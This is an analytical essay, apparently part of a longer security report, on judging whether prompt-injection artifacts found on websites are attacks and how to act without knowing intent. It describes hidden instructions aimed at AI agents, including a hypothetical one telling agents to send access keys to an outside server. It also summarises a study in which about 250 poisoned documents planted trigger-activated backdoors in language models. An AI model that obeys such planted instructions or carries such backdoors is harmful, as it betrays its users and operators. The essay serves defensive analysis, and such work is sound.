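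Security reports often label an artifact with a technique from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for breaking into computer networks. The labels give people a common vocabulary and help defenders find countermeasures.

A label such as "indirect prompt injection" describes what a text does to a model. Dishonest authors used that technique to get better reviews, and conference organisers used it to enforce their rules by catching reviewers who relied on AI. Both uses would get the same label. The catalogue's case studies also include both researchers' exercises and real attacks.

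An analyst can still mistake the label for proof of motive, because ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which represent an attacker's goals. The catalogue lists what attackers do, so it assumes the goal, and the analyst learns nothing about this particular author by looking up the technique.

Labels are also too general to connect two incidents. To form its temporary groups, Unit 42 compares the specific tools, commands and settings used, not just the ATT&CK categories. Finding prompt injections on two websites is likewise little evidence that the same person planted both.

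### Two wordings of one finding

An overstated report on the template might read:

> Threat actors have planted an attack toolkit on more than 1,000 websites in a coordinated campaign to sabotage AI systems.

Only the number is well supported, and even that is a count of hosts, many of which may belong to one operator. "Threat actors", "toolkit" and "coordinated" are accurate only if the campaign explanation is correct, and "sabotage" suggests that the text worked.

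A version that meets the standards is longer and less exciting. Its percentages are judgments informed by the matrix, since the matrix alone can't produce probabilities.

> Khodayari and colleagues found one instruction, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, on 1,018 hosts. Matching totals suggest that servers send it in a header named X-LLM, but this needs checking host by host. Most of these hosts likely (55–80%) got the text from a shared server setup or from owners copying a deterrent. A coordinated campaign is very unlikely (5–20%), and so is a research test. Confidence in these judgments is low because they rest on published totals and nobody has reported asking the owners. Signs of break-ins, or of one group controlling otherwise unrelated hosts, would make a campaign more likely. There is no evidence that this text has changed the behaviour of an AI system in everyday use.

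## When to assume a benign cause, and how to act without knowing intent

Even if a coordinated campaign is very unlikely, a company still has to decide whether its AI agents should read those thousand hosts, usually before anyone has asked the owners. In the meantime, some analysts would treat an odd artifact as harmless and others as hostile. Both have good arguments, and much of the disagreement goes away if you separate what an analyst says about an artifact from what a system does with it.

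### Do people over-read intention?

The main argument for assuming a benign cause is that open robots.txt files, hidden text and odd characters result from ordinary causes far more often than from attacks. Another is that people tend to see intention where there is none.

Rosset (2008) proposed in *It's no accident* that adults judge every action to be intentional at first and correct themselves only with effort. In one experiment, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and judged whether the person had acted on purpose. Those who had to answer quickly said yes more often. In another, people described what they imagined when reading such sentences, often a deliberate act, even for "She broke the vase". In the third, people who had sorted sentences into intentional and unintentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had sorted them by pleasantness.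 Rosset took this as a sign that judging something an accident takes more thought.

Later results are mixed. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that time pressure made no difference and that people responded faster to unintentional actions. In Brotherton and French's *Intention Seekers* (2015), students read 12 of Rosset's most ambiguous sentences and on average interpreted 7.5 of them as describing deliberate acts. But there is no correct answer about whether an imagined act was deliberate, so this shows a preference and not necessarily a mistake.

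*Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its five studies, people called simple, concrete actions intentional whatever they knew about the person's state of mind, but paid more attention to context when judging more abstract ones. If that carries over to websites, analysts will be too quick to assume that someone added a header on purpose, and more careful in judging whether that person wanted to sabotage AI. None of these experiments tested security analysts, so they support a benign default only modestly.

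The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), a chapter of Heuer's book, argues that analysts overestimate how far other governments follow a coordinated plan, partly because they seldom get evidence of blunders and routine procedures in time. It also warns that people overestimate how often they are the target of other people's behaviour. A researcher who works on AI security all day could easily make that mistake by assuming that a header meant for search engines is aimed at AI.

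Slowing down may help when judging intent. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, 2025) found that people who reasoned more deliberately, or took longer, were less biased towards calling harmful side effects intentional.

### Who pays for a false accusation

In March 2018, EUvsDisinfo publicly withdrew its disinformation label from articles by three Dutch outlets (a local newspaper and two websites). Schenk (2018), in *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure*, reports that the outlets had sued for a retraction and damages. EUvsDisinfo also lost political support. According to DutchNews.nl's *Cabinet to lobby Brussels to abolish ‘fake news’ watchdog* (2018), the interior minister had at first supported it but changed position after a majority of MPs backed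 a motion to lobby for its abolition.

Euromaidan Press' *Why are the Dutch demanding to shut down the EU’s only anti-propaganda service?* puts the project's list at around 4,000 cases. If the three retracted cases were the only errors, the error rate would be below one in a thousand, which is an excellent record. However, those errors came to light because the outlets could afford to contest them. The owner of a small blog whose address ends up on a list of threats, as Bailey's did, may never find out that it was listed.

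Companies that sell protection can benefit from a false alarm, while others bear the consequences. Sadeghi co-wrote NewsGuard's report on the Pravda network and now works at Alethea, a company that deals with online disinformation. Sadeghi's summary for Alethea states as fact that the network's aim was to reach AI models. A commercial interest makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't make a finding wrong. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article by researchers who did their own audit, complains that NewsGuard refused to share its prompts with journalists.

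### Perception hacking

A false or inflated warning can also help the people it warns about. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) describes what Facebook called perception hacking, in which propagandists exploit the public's expectation of interference to seem more powerful than they are. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Russian actors falsely claimed to control the outcome. In 2020, Iranian operators emailed people unsupported claims that they had hacked US voting systems. Facebook removed a network connected to that operation, and only about 700 people followed one or more of its Instagram accounts.

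Gleicher wrote, "Overstating the importance of these campaigns is exactly what these malicious actors want." Facebook had a reason to call campaigns on its platform small, but it published follower counts, so readers could judge the size themselves.

Alyukov and colleagues apply the same argument to LLM grooming. They write that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. According to Al Jazeera, some observers think the Pravda network exists mainly to signal Russia's influence to the West. If so, a headline about infected chatbots gives the operators what they wanted, whether or not any chatbot changed its answers.

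This is a reason to publish accurate numbers. It would be a bad reason to say nothing, since real campaigns also benefit from silence.

### The case against a benign default

Attackers can make their work look ordinary. The GlassWorm attackers hid a program in characters that looked like blank space, and anyone could write a malicious instruction in the style of a licence notice. The form of a perfect imitation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so examining it will never raise suspicion. An analyst who relies on form will miss every attack of this kind, despite being right about nearly every site.

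Attackers can easily exploit a default assumption that artifacts are benign if they know about it. If security teams announce that they ignore licence headers, for example, attackers have a reason to hide attacks there. The default is also hard to correct, because estimates of how common attacks are depend on the attacks people find. If nobody examines ordinary-looking artifacts, the measured rate stays low even when the real rate rises.

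Random checks help with both problems. Suppose a team fully examines one in 50 of the artifacts it would normally dismiss, selecting each independently. If an attacker plants 100 such artifacts, the team has an 87% chance of examining at least one.

Rare events can be worth preparing for when they are expensive. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $1,000, which may be more than a precaution costs.

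Security teams have a rule for acting without knowing intent, called "assume breach". They design a network as if an intruder were already inside, so every program gets only the access it needs and has to prove its identity each time it requests access. Because this doesn't require suspecting anyone in particular, a team can follow the rule when setting permissions and still assume a benign cause by default when writing reports.

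### What 250 documents can do

People who favour assuming the worst often cite an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its main result is solid evidence that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The researchers trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents.

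The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. To measure the gibberish it produced, the experimenters added it to 300 test prompts and calculated the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was. They counted an increase of 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

They also tested two other backdoors. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other, added during fine-tuning, made the finished chatbot comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

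None of this shows that 250 articles can change how a model answers ordinary questions about, say, the war in Ukraine. A backdoor is inactive until someone types the trigger. In addition, nearly all the training text that followed the trigger was gibberish from the 250 documents. By contrast, if a model is trained on 100,000 pages about the war, 250 false ones are only 0.25% of them.

The gap is smaller for obscure subjects. If just 20 other pages mention a village, 250 false articles would make up 93% of the coverage. A small campaign could plausibly have an effect this way, though the study didn't test it. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples gave chosen phrases a negative slant. Those examples were in a fine-tuning dataset, which is much smaller than a collection of web pages and harder for an outsider to reach.

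The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In its summary, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

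Retellings often omit these limits. In the subtitle of *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anand (2026) writes that fewer than 300 files can "mislead" a model. DFRLab writes that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models, and that the only fix is a full retrain. In the language-switching test, however, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

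The study is a reason to take small amounts of poisoned text seriously, but it doesn't make any particular strange web page more likely to be poisoned.

### A threshold for each action

How sure an analyst needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of acting when there is no attack (a false alarm), and *M* the cost of doing nothing when there is one (a miss). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

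*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The table applies this to three actions, using made-up losses. Its last column shows the likelihood ratio the evidence would need if one site in 1,000 were hostile.

| Action | False alarm | Miss | Act above | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip hidden text before a model reads the page | 1 | 100 | 1% | 10 |
| Put the site on a shared blocklist | 10 | 20 | 33% | 500 |
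| Name an attacker | 50 | 10 | 83% | 5,000 |

Stripping text from a harmless page usually does little damage, while missing an attack on an agent could do a lot. Accusations call for more caution, because a false one can ruin someone's reputation, and waiting another week to name a real attacker often does little harm. The 83% figure falls within the range US intelligence agencies call "very likely".

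When deciding whether to name someone, *p* has to be the probability that this particular person or group carried out an attack. That can't be higher than the probability that an attack happened, and it is usually much lower.

In the earlier example, a site with hidden text had about a 2% chance of being hostile, which justifies stripping the text but none of the other actions in the table. Allowing for screen-reader labels on ordinary sites lowers the chance to about 0.4%, so even stripping isn't worthwhile at these costs. But if the agent reading the page can spend a company's money, a miss might cost 10,000 instead of 100. The threshold for stripping would then be 0.01%, so it would make sense again.

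The formula assumes the action prevents all the harm. If stripping stops only half of it, the benefit halves and the threshold rises to about 2%.

The threshold for naming an attacker also depends on whose harm the analyst counts. A security company that ignores the harm to the site's owner might rate the harm of a false accusation at 2 instead of 50. That would lower its threshold from 83% to 17%, even if the company were honest. Since these ratings are guesses, it helps to try several values and publish them so that readers can object.

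### Defences that don't depend on intent

**An agent can treat outside text as data.** For example, a shopping agent can be split into two models. The first has no tools. It reads the web page and fills in a form with the price, delivery date and stock level. Ordinary software checks that the price is a number, and the second model uses the form to decide what to buy without seeing the page. An instruction hidden on the page then has no direct way to reach the model that can spend money. A false price can still get through, and this design works less well for summaries, which need free text. Telling a model that the text is untrusted is a weaker defense, since such warnings did not eliminate the effect in the llms.txt experiment.

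Removing hidden text also has drawbacks, because an agent may need screen-reader labels to tell which button closes a menu. A more careful filter would remove only text that no visitor could reach by opening menus or using a screen reader. A classifier that detects injections can add another layer of defence, but it makes errors, so it works poorly as the only one.

Operators can limit an agent to what its task requires. One that summarises news, for example, doesn't need access to passwords or permission to send email. If it can't contact unfamiliar servers, it can't answer a researcher's honeypot or send data to a thief, so nobody has to work out which of them wrote the instruction. For actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments, installing software and deleting files, the system can ask a person for approval. This works only if the person sees the real command, including invisible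 characters, and doesn't get so many requests that they approve them out of habit.

DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and removing low-quality or harmful material before training. Many filters work without any knowledge of the author's intent. A filter that removes gibberish will catch a poisoned document, a tarpit page and a badly converted PDF. Removing near-duplicates reduces the weight of both propaganda and spam. Removing unreliable news sites requires judging their accuracy, which is easier to check than whether their owners were thinking about AI.

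Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Inspecting the data is not enough by itself. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned a response chosen by the attacker that never appeared in its training text, and they recommend also checking for backdoors after training. Filters can also do damage, since one that drops every page with zero-width characters would remove a lot of ordinary Persian text.

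The analyst should email the site's owner to ask whether, when and why they added the artifact. The analyst should quote the artifact and give its location, but not call it an attack, partly because the owner may be the victim of one. If the site may have been hacked, the analyst should find a phone number or another address that doesn't depend on the site, since an intruder could be reading email sent to the site's own address.

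The formula also limits how much effort it is worth spending to find out whether the owner is an attacker. Suppose the chance is 40%. With the values in the table, naming the owner has an expected loss of 30 and waiting has an expected loss of 4. An answer that settled the question would save those 4, so asking is worthwhile if the loss from asking is less than 4. A real answer is worth less, because the owner might lie.

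### What should end the default

Investigators should stop assuming a benign cause when they find evidence that is much more probable under an attack than under any ordinary explanation. Neither strangeness nor a large number of copies meets this test. An owner's failure to answer emails about the artifact is only weak evidence of an attack. If 90% of attackers and 70% of ordinary owners ignored such emails, silence would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

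Suppose the licence header from the start of this report now includes an instruction for AI systems to send their access keys to an outside server, and that such text is 500 times as common on hostile sites as on harmless ones. If one site in 1,000 is hostile, the probability of an attack rises to about 33%. That is high enough to justify blocking the request but too low to justify an accusation, because people do write such things as pranks, and the text might also be a test.

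The analyst then finds that the server is running and stores any keys it receives. If this is 20 times as common among thieves as among pranksters and testers who write the same text, the probability rises to 91%. Private messages about the plan could also raise it, as could an edit history that shows someone rewriting the instruction until AI agents obeyed it, provided the agents weren't the author's own. A page that shows false claims to AI crawlers and something else to people could too, once the analyst has ruled out defensive decoys.

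At 91%, the analyst can call the header an attack and warn people whose agents may have read it. But if there is an 80% chance that the owner wrote the text and a 20% chance that an intruder did, the probability that the owner is the attacker is about 73%, which is below the threshold for naming anyone. The analyst should contact the owner, who may need help removing the text.
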